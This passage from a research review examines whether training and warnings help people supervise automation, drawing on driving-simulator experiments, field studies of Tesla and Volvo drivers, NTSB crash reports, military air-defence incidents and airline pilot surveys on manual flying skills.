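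Almost all the behavioural results were measured on the same day as the lesson. In DeGuzman's online experiment, people's judgments no longer differed by which lesson they had received when she asked again at least four weeks later. By then only three participants had encountered any of the limits they had learned about, and only one had taken over in anticipation.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues studied 36 people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance. Participants read an owner's manual, studied a short illustrated summary on a tablet, or practised eight difficult situations in a simulator. Within a week, they drove a car with both systems on real roads for about 37 minutes, mostly on highways, accompanied by an experimenter.

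The drivers remembered what they had learned. Among those who had read the manual, scores on multiple-choice questions rose by 49 percentage points straight after the lesson and were still 46 points above their original level after the road drive, though the drive itself may have refreshed their memory. The tablet group switched the two systems on about 1.4 times as often as the manual group. Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe this as safer engagement, but drivers may have switched the systems on more often because they were using them selectively or simply because they liked them. The experiment did not measure where drivers looked or how they dealt with a hazard.

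| Experiment | Content taught | Outcome | Effect | Delay before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGuzman and Donmez | Driver's responsibility | Long glances; takeover time | Fewer long glances than both other groups; takeover no faster than with no training | Same session |
| DeGuzman and Donmez | System's limits | Long glances; takeover time | More long glances than the responsibility group; slowest takeover | Same session |
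| DeGuzman, online | Limits or responsibility | Stated trust and reliance | Limits lesson made people more inclined to take over everywhere; difference later disappeared | Same session, then at least four weeks |
| Japanese simulator experiment | Capabilities, limits or minimal instruction | Takeover time after an alert | 2.1, 2.8 and 2.7 seconds; only the first two differed significantly | Same session |
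| Zhang, Kim and Brennan | Overtrust and reduced awareness, added to a lesson on the car | Switching the system off at its limits | No better decisions and no faster reactions | Same session |
| Wang and colleagues | Distraction, limits and responsibility, with or without practice | Takeover time after a request; long glances | About 0.8 seconds faster; fewer long glances | Same session |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Functions and limits, in three formats | Quiz scores; use on real roads | Knowledge retained; tablet group switched systems on more often than manual group | Up to a week |

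### The simulator and the road

People may behave differently in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. In DeGuzman's simulator, a collision made no sound and the car passed through the other vehicle. She suggests that participants may have felt more comfortable looking away for two seconds than they would in a real car, which could be why the lessons affected only longer glances.

Hazards also occurred about once every three minutes in her experiment. Small errors may be nearly that common on real roads. In 2022 road tests that Zhang, Kim and Brennan cite, five partial automation systems drifted out of their lane, failed to slow down or made a similar mistake about once every eight miles. But a driver who has corrected many small drifts may never have had the car fail to brake for a stationary vehicle, and so may be less ready for it than her participants were.

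Participants in these experiments also had to take the lesson, whereas drivers in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* could choose whether to use the training materials on a 107-mile drive.

DeGuzman's result may also depend on the attention monitor, because each beep could remind drivers of the lesson. Every driver had the monitor, so the beeps alone can't explain why the responsibility group made fewer long glances, but the lesson might have had less effect without them. The touchscreen could also remind drivers of the lesson, because each time they looked at it they had to decide when to look back at the road. Shortening a glance is more like making a deliberate choice than like staying alert with nothing else to do.

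Most of the simulator drives were also too short to test whether a lesson helps people stay alert. DeGuzman's drives lasted six and a half minutes each, and the Japanese drive lasted 15 minutes, about when vigilance tends to fade. The Michigan road drive was long enough, but nobody recorded the drivers' attention. To test this, researchers could give some drivers a lesson about fading attention, have all the drivers supervise a reliable car for an hour without a distracting task, and then stage a failure with no alert.

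## Field observation and accident reports: people who had been warned

Field studies follow people for weeks as they use automation on ordinary trips, and accident reports describe real failures. Most of the people in both had been instructed or warned, so this evidence can show whether informed supervisors still stop watching. It seldom includes uninformed people for comparison.

### Google's commuters

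In the autumn of 2012, Google lent cars that could drive themselves on the freeway to employees who had not helped develop them. Google told these volunteers that the technology was at an early stage, and that they had to pay attention 100% of the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this and knew that a camera would film them. According to *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), an account by Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, they did not pay attention as they should have. One of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

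John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, gave more details in 2019, reported in Matousek's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*. Google had told the employees in the trial, which Krafcik dated to 2013, that it would take the car away from anyone the cameras caught breaking the rules. Some broke them anyway, and one fell asleep at about 55 mph. Google then abandoned the system. Krafcik had earlier told reporters that people found it hard to take over again because they had "lost contextual awareness", according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*.

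An instruction, a signed promise, a camera and the threat of losing the car did not keep all of Waymo's volunteers watching. The trial can't show how much worse they would have done without these measures. In its account, Waymo does not report how many volunteers took part or how often they looked away. Waymo also used the account to explain why it chose to build cars that need no driver, so it had a reason to pick the most alarming moments.

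Google seems to have told its employees about their duty and the software's immaturity, but not that their own attention was likely to fade. DeGuzman's responsibility-focused lesson was similar, and it shortened drivers' glances away from the road in a single session. But the Google volunteers had weeks of uneventful commuting in which to forget the instruction or decide it was too strict. Waymo concluded that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works". The volunteers all reported that the system made the commute less stressful and tiring, and some of that relief may have come from not watching the road.

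### Two people who knew better

Mica Endsley is an engineer known for her research on situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. She drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her own awareness and the problems she had with the automation. Her awareness varied more with the automation on than when she drove by hand. It was sometimes better, but she was also susceptible to distraction. She also had trouble keeping track of which mode the car was in and dealing with modes that interacted unexpectedly.

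One driver's record is weak evidence of how other experts would do, and hers may overstate how attentive she normally is. Having to write down how attentive she was gave her an extra reason to be attentive, and she could only record the lapses she noticed. But few people can have known more about the risk, and she could still be distracted.

Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, knew Autopilot, the company's partial driving automation, but not the psychology of supervising it. He tested the system in the weeks before its first fatal crash in the United States in 2016. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email in which he praised it and admitted that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". A lesson would have told him nothing new, because he already knew the rule and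 broke it when the car made that comfortable.

### A month in a Volvo

Anecdotes like these don't show how common such behaviour is or how it changes over time. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvos to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. The researchers used cameras to measure how much of the participants' highway driving time was spent on distractions such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming.

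Everyone first had about 90 minutes of individual training. The first two groups heard mainly about Pilot Assist's limitations and the conditions it was designed for, while the third heard mainly about its benefits.

| Group | Emphasis of training | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | Limitations | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
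| B (10 drivers) | Limitations | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | Benefits | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, drivers who had heard about Pilot Assist's limitations were less distracted when using it than when driving by hand, but in the next two weeks they were more distracted when using it. Drivers who had heard about its benefits spent nearly a third of their time with Pilot Assist on other activities from the beginning.

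These figures could mean that the lesson on limitations worked for two weeks before its effect wore off, but there are other possible explanations. Volvo updated the software between one group and the next. The researchers recruited group C by different rules, and its members drove more than twice as many hours as those in either other group. People may also be careful for the first two weeks with any unfamiliar system, whatever they have heard about it. Separating these influences would have required giving the two kinds of training to similar drivers with the same software.

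The rise in groups A and B also comes from very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. The 24.7% for group B therefore represents roughly nine minutes of distraction among ten people. The statistical model still found a significant increase for group B, whose odds of distraction were 4.4 times as high as before, but with an uncertainty range from 1.2 to 15.8. For group A, the increase in total distraction was not significant, although these drivers did take both hands off the wheel much more often, for 6.2% of the time instead of 0.5%. (IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) also describes group A, with figures that IIHS later corrected because of errors in coding the video. It is not a separate confirmation.)

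Group B's distractions changed in kind as well as amount. With Pilot Assist on, the share of time these drivers spent on phones and the car's controls fell from 6.7% to 1.3%, while the share spent on activities such as eating and grooming rose from 1.1% to 24.0%. Reagan and colleagues suggest that news about attempts to ban handheld phones in Massachusetts may have made drivers in the later groups more careful with phones. If so, the publicity made them warier of phones without keeping them from other distractions, though nine minutes of distraction is too little data to be sure.

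More distraction doesn't necessarily mean more crashes. A driver who eats a sandwich while the car steers may be safer than one who eats it while steering. Reagan and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether partial automation makes drivers safer overall. But the study does show that people who had just had an hour and a half of personal instruction still gave part of their attention to other things.

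### Learning to satisfy the alarm

The Volvo drivers had one lesson at the start, whereas a Tesla also reminds drivers throughout the trip. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. When Autopilot did not detect force on the steering wheel, it showed an icon, a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

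Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, and all but 72 ended at the first, silent stage. By the fourth week, drivers were getting more reminders than in the first but answering them sooner. Reminders that ended at the silent stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

Drivers answered the reminders promptly, but their attention did not improve. In the seconds around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share spent looking down or over the shoulder was nine points higher. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. In 126 cases they had silenced the reminder with a knee or another part of the body. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that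 drivers would learn whatever the system taught them, even if the lesson was that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" (IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024)).

The number of reminders is a poor measure of inattention by itself. The sensor responded to force rather than touch, and drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of the first-stage reminders. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only during reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them, so the study doesn't show how attentive people were for the rest of the drive. Some drivers also received far more reminders than others.

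Drivers may have learned from being locked out of Autopilot. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. However, one driver, who evidently did not learn quickly, accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts and once tried to switch Autopilot back on two seconds after losing it.

Experience with automation differs from awareness of its risks. Over a month of driving, these people learned when the next reminder would come and that the car usually stayed in its lane, but not what would happen when it didn't. The Volvo and Tesla studies trained everyone at the start and then observed the effect of time. Their results suggest that experience can weaken the habits of trained drivers, but they can't show how untrained drivers would have behaved.

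### Mountain View: a driver who knew the spot

On the morning of March 23, 2018, a software engineer was driving to work at Apple in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. In Mountain View, California, the car steered into the paved triangle between the freeway's main lanes and a left exit, accelerated from about 63 to 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. A crash 11 days earlier had wrecked the cushion that should have softened the impact. The engineer died of his injuries.

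He had been given many warnings. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations in the owner's manual. Before drivers could use the steering function, they had to accept on-screen instructions to use it only if they would watch the road, keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The instructions also ruled out roads with faded lane markings, and the markings around the triangle were worn. Two of these instructions appeared again every time a driver switched Autopilot on. His wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. He watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time and sometimes posted in an online group for owners.

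He also knew about this particular failure. Four days before the crash, he had texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the same junction. His family and a friend told investigators that it had happened many times. The investigators found two likely instances in the car's logs, on February 27 and March 19. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds.

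On March 23 he did not steer back or otherwise try to avoid the barrier, and the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. A strategy game was open on his phone. The phone's logs don't show whether he was holding it, but its data use over the previous 11 and a half minutes was typical of online play. The same game had been active during his drive to work on each of the four previous days, including March 19.

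The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because Autopilot made a steering error and the driver didn't respond. It attributed his failure to respond to overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, likely by the game. It added that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had made it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive.

In laboratory terms, this man had had both awareness instruction and failure exposure. Like Bahner's trainees, he seems to have become good at catching the kind of failure he had met, because he caught it at least twice. But his knowledge could help only if he recalled it in time, and a game left him little attention for that. He may also have remembered the junction and expected to recover as before, since every successful correction had shown him both that the car could fail there and that he could deal with it. He is unlikely to have thought that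 a repair had solved the problem, because the near miss he reported happened on March 19, a week after the car's service of March 6 to 12.

The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the vehicle as a factor. CIEHF's *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a critique from Britain's professional body for ergonomics, argues that the driver's familiarity may have contributed by leading him to trust the system too much. That is plausible for the route as a whole, where Autopilot usually worked, but it explains less about the junction, where he had good reason to distrust it.

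CIEHF also objects to the word "distraction", which suggests that something drew the driver away from his main task. It prefers "inattention", because he seems to have chosen to play the game morning after morning. The distinction affects the remedy, because even if an employer forbids phones or a manufacturer locks the games on them, as the NTSB recommended, a driver who no longer regards driving as his main task may find something else to do, as the Volvo drivers in group B did.

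The term "overreliance" also calls for some care, because investigators could not ask this driver what he believed and inferred it from what he did. This risks the circular reasoning that Merritt and colleagues criticised in research on complacency, where a belief is inferred from behaviour and then used to explain it. The daily games are some independent evidence of what he believed.

The NTSB also found inattention and overreliance in three other crashes involving Autopilot. In Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Teslas drove into trucks that were crossing the road, and both Tesla drivers died. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla hit a fire truck parked across the lane with its emergency lights on. The investigators noted that the drivers in Williston and Culver City had used the system in ways "inconsistent with guidance and warnings from the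 manufacturer".

### Tempe: a person whose job was to watch

Owners buy a car like this partly to make driving easier, but a test driver's whole job is to supervise the car. On the evening of March 18, 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, a test car with an experimental Uber driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

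Uber had trained the operator to watch the road and take over if necessary, and it prohibited phone use at the wheel. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for lacking adequate measures against complacency, which was a well-known problem in the industry.

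Neither person seems to have started out watching carefully, so the finding that vigilance fades after 15 to 20 minutes probably doesn't explain either crash. The operator was occupied with her phone throughout, and the Mountain View driver had apparently been playing a game for much of the nearly 19 minutes that Autopilot had been on continuously.

These two cases fit poorly with the idea that awareness mainly improves deliberate choices. Using a phone at the wheel is a deliberate choice, at least at first, and both people had been clearly instructed to stay attentive. The cases do not refute the idea, since it predicts only that informed people will make such choices less often. But they show that a choice can become a habit, after which the person may not weigh the risk again.

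### Hands-free driving

Newer systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel and use a camera to check where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) describes two crashes involving Ford's version, BlueCruise, eight days apart in 2024. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car in the middle lane at night and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. According to the report, neither Ford driver braked or steered before impact.

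The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver had been looking at the car's infotainment screen and had relied too much on the automation. It concluded that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and had probably been using a phone. Drivers directly ahead of both Fords had dodged the stationary cars moments earlier, so an attentive driver had some chance of avoiding them. It would not have been easy, since the driver who swerved in Philadelphia lost control and hit the barriers.

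The cameras did little to help. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without setting it off. The system also could not distinguish between a driver watching the road and one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. The Tesla drivers in Mueller's study learned to satisfy a sensor in the steering wheel, and satisfying Ford's camera took just as little attention.

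These crashes provide more evidence about reminders than about knowledge. The Philadelphia crash is a particularly poor test of awareness because a drunk driver may know all the rules and be unable to follow them. The NTSB called for federal performance standards, better recording of crash data, better monitoring of drivers and changes to BlueCruise, rather than for better-informed drivers.

### Missile crews taught to trust and to doubt

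Armed forces can control what their operators learn much more closely than a car company can control what drivers learn. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, help identify them and guide missiles to intercept them. Operators can set either system to fire without human action.

The Army encouraged Patriot crews to rely on the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and gave crews too little practice in judgement. The system also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two involved wrongly classified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

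In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. These were commission errors that the human veto did not prevent. But the crews reacted quickly and trusted the system because the Army had taught them to, so they are not an example of people who ignored a warning about automation bias. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the displays, the software and the operating procedures.

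In the Navy, by contrast, several sailors help identify each aircraft, even when AEGIS could do it alone, and a training manual told them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of an AEGIS ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.

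Unlike the Patriot operators, who accepted a machine's mistake, the crew of the *Vincennes* failed to use a machine's correct answer. General scepticism can lead to this kind of error, as it does in experiments with AI advice. Stress is another possible explanation, and the crew may have misread the display without ever deciding to distrust it. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

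The comparison is also weaker evidence about training than it looks. The manual that warned of faulty equipment dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't prove what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. It even told sailors to assume that an aircraft was hostile if it gave no correct identification signal and time was short, so a sailor could follow the manual and still shoot down an airliner. And a handful of incidents in two wars can't show which service's approach causes fewer mistakes without data on how often each crew had correctly overruled or followed its system.

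### The accidents that did not happen

One informed person who fails is enough to prove that awareness does not guarantee safe supervision. The Mountain View driver knew about a specific fault and the Tempe operator knew what the duty was, yet both failed. Their cases don't prove the same for every kind of awareness, because nothing suggests that either had learned much about how attention fades or how people overestimate their ability to recover.

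Such cases also can't show how much awareness helps, because drivers who intervene in time seldom appear in accident reports. The Mountain View driver is a rare exception. The NTSB found his two successful corrections only because he failed to make a third on March 23 and died at the same place. These three events don't give a success rate either, because investigators examined only 15 days of logs, and only an hour of each morning.

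A simple calculation shows how misleading the accidents can be. Let *q* be the share of drivers who are informed, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that an informed and an uninformed driver crash when the automation makes a dangerous mistake. If both groups meet such mistakes equally often, the share of crashes that involve informed drivers is

*q* × *a* / [*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*]

Suppose that 90% of drivers have been informed about the risks of automation, and that this halves their chance of crashing when the automation makes a dangerous mistake, from 10% to 5%. If 10,000 drivers each meet one such mistake, 450 informed drivers and 100 uninformed drivers will crash. Informed drivers account for 82% of the crashes, even though the information prevented 450 others. If the information had no effect, they would account for 90%. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, updated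 in April 2026, lists six completed investigations, which are too few to distinguish 82% from 90%.

The problem is worse with Autopilot because every driver had to accept the on-screen notice before using the steering function. Every crash therefore involves a driver who received the warning, whether the warning prevents most crashes or none.

Investigators also choose which crashes to examine, and they are drawn to deaths and new technology. Reagan and colleagues note that the fatal crashes investigated are not representative of all cars with partial automation. Regulators see more cases, but a larger collection of crashes still omits drivers who were about to misuse the system and decided against it. Kahn and colleagues report that NHTSA examined nearly 1,000 crashes in its Autopilot inquiry and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

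To measure the benefit, researchers would need to count the automation's dangerous mistakes, including those that ended harmlessly, among drivers who had received different instruction. Cars already record some of the necessary data. At Mountain View, the evidence of a rescue was that Autopilot steered left and the driver steered right within the next two seconds. Searching the logs of thousands of cars for that pattern would reveal many more rescues. Comparing drivers randomly assigned different lessons would then show whether the lessons contributed to the rescues.

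## Surveys: what people know about inattention and skill loss, and whether they act on it

Surveys can reach people who supervise automation without crashing, most of whom accident reports leave out. Researchers have asked drivers whom they would blame for a crash and pilots how often they fly by hand. Pilots who know that skill fades have to practise, which they can plan before takeoff, while drivers who know that attention fades still have to keep watching the road. If awareness mainly improves deliberate choices, pilots should find it easier than drivers to act on what they know.

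### Blaming the driver

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each person read one of five versions of a story. A partially automated car had driven well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver, Robyn, to take over at once. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. Robyn had been watching the road in one version, and in the other four had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

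Participants understood that distraction reduces awareness and the ability to take over. The study's statistical model implies that, on a 100-point scale, they rated Robyn's awareness at about 81 when Robyn was attentive and about 34 when Robyn was distracted. The corresponding ratings for the ability to take over were about 75 and 41. Participants still held Robyn mainly responsible and rated the responsibility of the car and its manufacturer more than 50 points lower. They blamed Robyn about as much for a wandering mind as for choosing to read the news.

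Beckers and colleagues infer that the public may not know how automation affects drivers, and they call for better public awareness. Their evidence is indirect, because they asked how well a distracted driver could respond, not how likely a driver is to become distracted after an hour of letting the car steer. Someone could know that minds wander and still blame the driver, Robyn, for using a system that required constant attention. Many participants gave reasons like this, for example that drivers choose to use the automation and should know from the manual what it demands.

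Few participants mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, when they explained their ratings. This is the best sign that they didn't know about those limits, but people don't write down everything they know. Those who did mention the limits blamed the driver less. Beckers and colleagues did not tell any participants about the research on attention, and they acknowledge that doing so might not change whom people blame. Most participants also had little experience to draw on, since 201 of the original 250 never or rarely drove a partially automated car.

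Shifting blame away from drivers might not make them safer. A driver who learns that nobody can watch an automated car for long might plan more breaks, or he might decide that a crash would be the manufacturer's fault. DeGuzman's lesson instead stressed drivers' responsibility, and it reduced long glances away from the road. If most drivers already think as Beckers and colleagues' participants did, they probably learned little from that lesson, but it may have worked as a timely reminder.

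### What people think they should do and what they expect to do

A questionnaire about monitoring comes slightly closer to measuring behaviour than one about blame. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten questions that turned out to measure two separate attitudes. Five concern handing work to automation when busy, and five concern watching the automation once it is running. Only the answers about watching predicted how often people expected to check the automation when busy.

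These results limit how well a questionnaire can identify complacent supervisors. An older, widely used scale mostly measures how much people trust particular machines, such as cash dispensers and medical scanners, and scores on it had almost no relation to how often people expected to check. The newer questions, about attitudes to monitoring, predict expected checking only modestly. The paper's abstract gives the correlation as 0.42, but in its tables that figure is a regression coefficient and the correlation is 0.38. A correlation of 0.38 means that attitudes to monitoring account for about 14% of the variation in how often people expect to check.

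The scale does not test whether people know that complacency exists, so it can't show whether informed people monitor more. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Average agreement was 4.0 that people should pay attention to an automated aid's performance even if it can help them, but only about 3.3 that they were likely to watch automation carefully for errors even when they had a lot to do. They also leaned towards agreeing that careful watching takes time from "more important or interesting things". The first two statements differ in wording, so the exact gap means little, but it suggests that many people already accept that they should monitor automation and doubt that they would do so on a busy day. Reminding them to monitor it would not reduce their other work.

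### Pilots who value practice and rarely get it

Airline pilots have heard about skill loss for years, and most believe it happens. In a European Aviation Safety Agency survey, 80% of 151 respondents agreed that basic manual and cognitive flying skills decline without enough practice, according to AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013). The survey also found that 68% agreed that when automation reaches its limits and disconnects, the tasks left to the pilots could be beyond their capabilities.

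IATA, the airlines' international trade association, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), though many skipped some questions. When asked when manual practice becomes less important, 3,111 of the 3,778 who answered chose "never". IATA also asked on what share of their approaches to an airport they switched off some of the automation, and the table shows how many pilots answered zero. The autothrottle controls engine power. The flight director shows the pilot which way to steer on a display, so a pilot can fly "by hand" while still following a computer's instructions.

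| Switched off during the approach | Pilots who answered | Pilots who never do this |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 3,276 | 614 (19%) |
| Autopilot and autothrottle | 3,155 | 1,375 (44%) |
| Autopilot, autothrottle and flight director | 3,113 | 1,650 (53%) |

The figures for the autopilot alone are hard to interpret. 614 pilots said they never switched it off and 526 said they did so on every approach, but some of the 526 may have been counting the last few hundred feet before touchdown. The last row shows more clearly that over half the pilots never flew an approach without any of the three aids.

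IATA published the answers to each question separately, so its report does not show directly whether the pilots who value practice are the ones who get it. But only 667 pilots gave an answer other than "never" to the question about the importance of practice. Even if all 667 were among the 1,650 who never switch everything off, the other 983 in that group (about 60%) must think that manual practice is as important as ever, provided that they answered both questions.

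Some of these pilots may practise in a simulator instead. Nearly 90% of pilots said their airline used simulators to train manual flying in its regular refresher sessions, but about 60% said manual flying took up less than a fifth of that training. Many commented that the simulator develops technique but can't replace real weather, traffic and consequences.

The survey may exaggerate how much pilots in general care about manual flying, because pilots with strong views on it have more reason to finish a 42-question questionnaire. That would not explain away the 983, however, because they care and still don't fly this way.

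### What stops them

When IATA asked pilots to rank eight possible causes of declining manual skill, 1,129 put airline policies that favour automation first, about 35% of those who ranked that cause. (The report prints the share as 5.25%, apparently missing a digit.) Lack of practice came second with 762, and fatigue third with 551.

Airlines' rules on manual flying vary widely by region. Among pilots based in Europe, 57% said that their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limitations, compared with 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. Pilots in Europe also reported more manual flying. IATA's survey included 1,592 pilots from Europe and 1,356 from the Middle East and North Africa, of whom 943 and 406 respectively said that they had recently flown manually during approaches. Airlines in the two regions differ in their routes, aircraft and recruitment, so the rules may not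 explain the whole gap. But a pilot whose airline forbids him to switch off the flight director can't practise without it on the job, however well he understands the risk.

Official permission to fly manually isn't always enough to get pilots to do it. Airlines record data from every flight, and software flags any that stray outside set limits on speed, height or descent. Several pilots told IATA that their company officially encouraged manual flying but punished the deviations that came with it. One summed up the usual response as "Better to stay out of trouble and under the radar". Flight recording is meant to improve safety, but a pilot who expects a reprimand for a slightly untidy approach has a reason to leave the autopilot on. Official advice that airlines should encourage manual flying will change little if their safety departments treat manual flying as a source of violations.

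Pilots also said that they avoided manual flying in bad weather or poor visibility, in busy airspace and when tired. Hand-flying makes more work for the colleague who monitors, and 82% thought that it affected how the crew worked together. These are good reasons not to practise on a particular flight, since practising adds a little risk to that flight and helps only if the automation fails on a later one. But a pilot who finds a good reason on every flight will never practise. A supervisor makes a similar calculation when deciding whether a check is worth the effort, except that each missed practice session also makes the next one slightly harder. In the survey, 37% of pilots said that they had at some point been reluctant to disengage the autopilot.

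The people who could change the rules don't always know how well their pilots fly manually. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training heads and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Of those surveyed, 30% admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents again named fear of flight data monitoring as an obstacle. One remarked that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones, although they presumably need it more. The percentage is only a rough guide because the survey covered so few airlines, and it comes from a conference talk by the head of the company that ran the survey.

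Practising flying by hand is a deliberate choice, so knowing the risks ought to improve it, but many of these pilots are not free to choose. This limits what we can learn from their surveys about awareness. Finding out whether worry leads to practice would require comparing worried and unworried pilots under the same rules. Even that could mislead, because a pilot who worries after noticing his own skills slipping may practise more and still fly worse than his unworried colleagues. Other pilots practise because they enjoy it, and several told IATA that flying by hand was the best part of the job.

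### Rating oneself

Most pilots who accept that pilots' skills decline still think their own are good. In IATA's survey, 68% rated their manual flying good or very good, and fewer than 4% called it weak or insufficient. IATA adds that instructors' grades in simulator sessions are less favorable. A pilot can believe that skills decline and still rate his own highly without contradiction, since he can be worse than he used to be and still be good. But a pilot who thinks the problem lies mainly with his colleagues will feel less need to practice in the simulator.

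A pilot's own account of how much he practises may not be reliable either. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 pilots, about 75% of whom said they often practised basic instrument skills. The pilots then flew five basic manoeuvres in a simulator without autothrottle, flight director or map display. Their average grades were significantly below the standard the US aviation regulator sets for airline pilots. They may have practised less than they said, or practised with some of the aids on, which would have left them unprepared for a test without any.

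### Practising the wrong skill

The skills involved in flying by hand fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Eleven said that they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to maintain their skills, but only two also turned off the flight director. None ever practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, though all had trained in it thoroughly early in their careers.

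The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, though they struggled in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing. During that time, those steering by hand with the flight director on missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. They had more serious trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

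Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such failures. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, yet 12 of them followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, all but one flew on until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, these pilots would resemble Bahner's trainees, whose wariness was also narrow.

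These results suggest that the advice to practise by hand is too simple. A pilot who has heard about skill loss may switch off the autopilot on a clear day while the flight computer still navigates and the map shows his position. He then practises controlling the aircraft, the skill that lasts longest, but not navigating and keeping track of his position, which fade. IATA's respondents seem to have some sense of where they are weak. Of the 3,358 who answered, 1,503 felt less competent at handling failures of the flight controls, and only 317 at basic handling of pitch and thrust.

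*Flying the Needles* (2016), however, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach without a flight director and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. The two studies may disagree only about how much these skills fade. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and their sample of 16 pilots was too small to reveal a slight decline. They also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they inferred what had faded from what the pilots had once learned.

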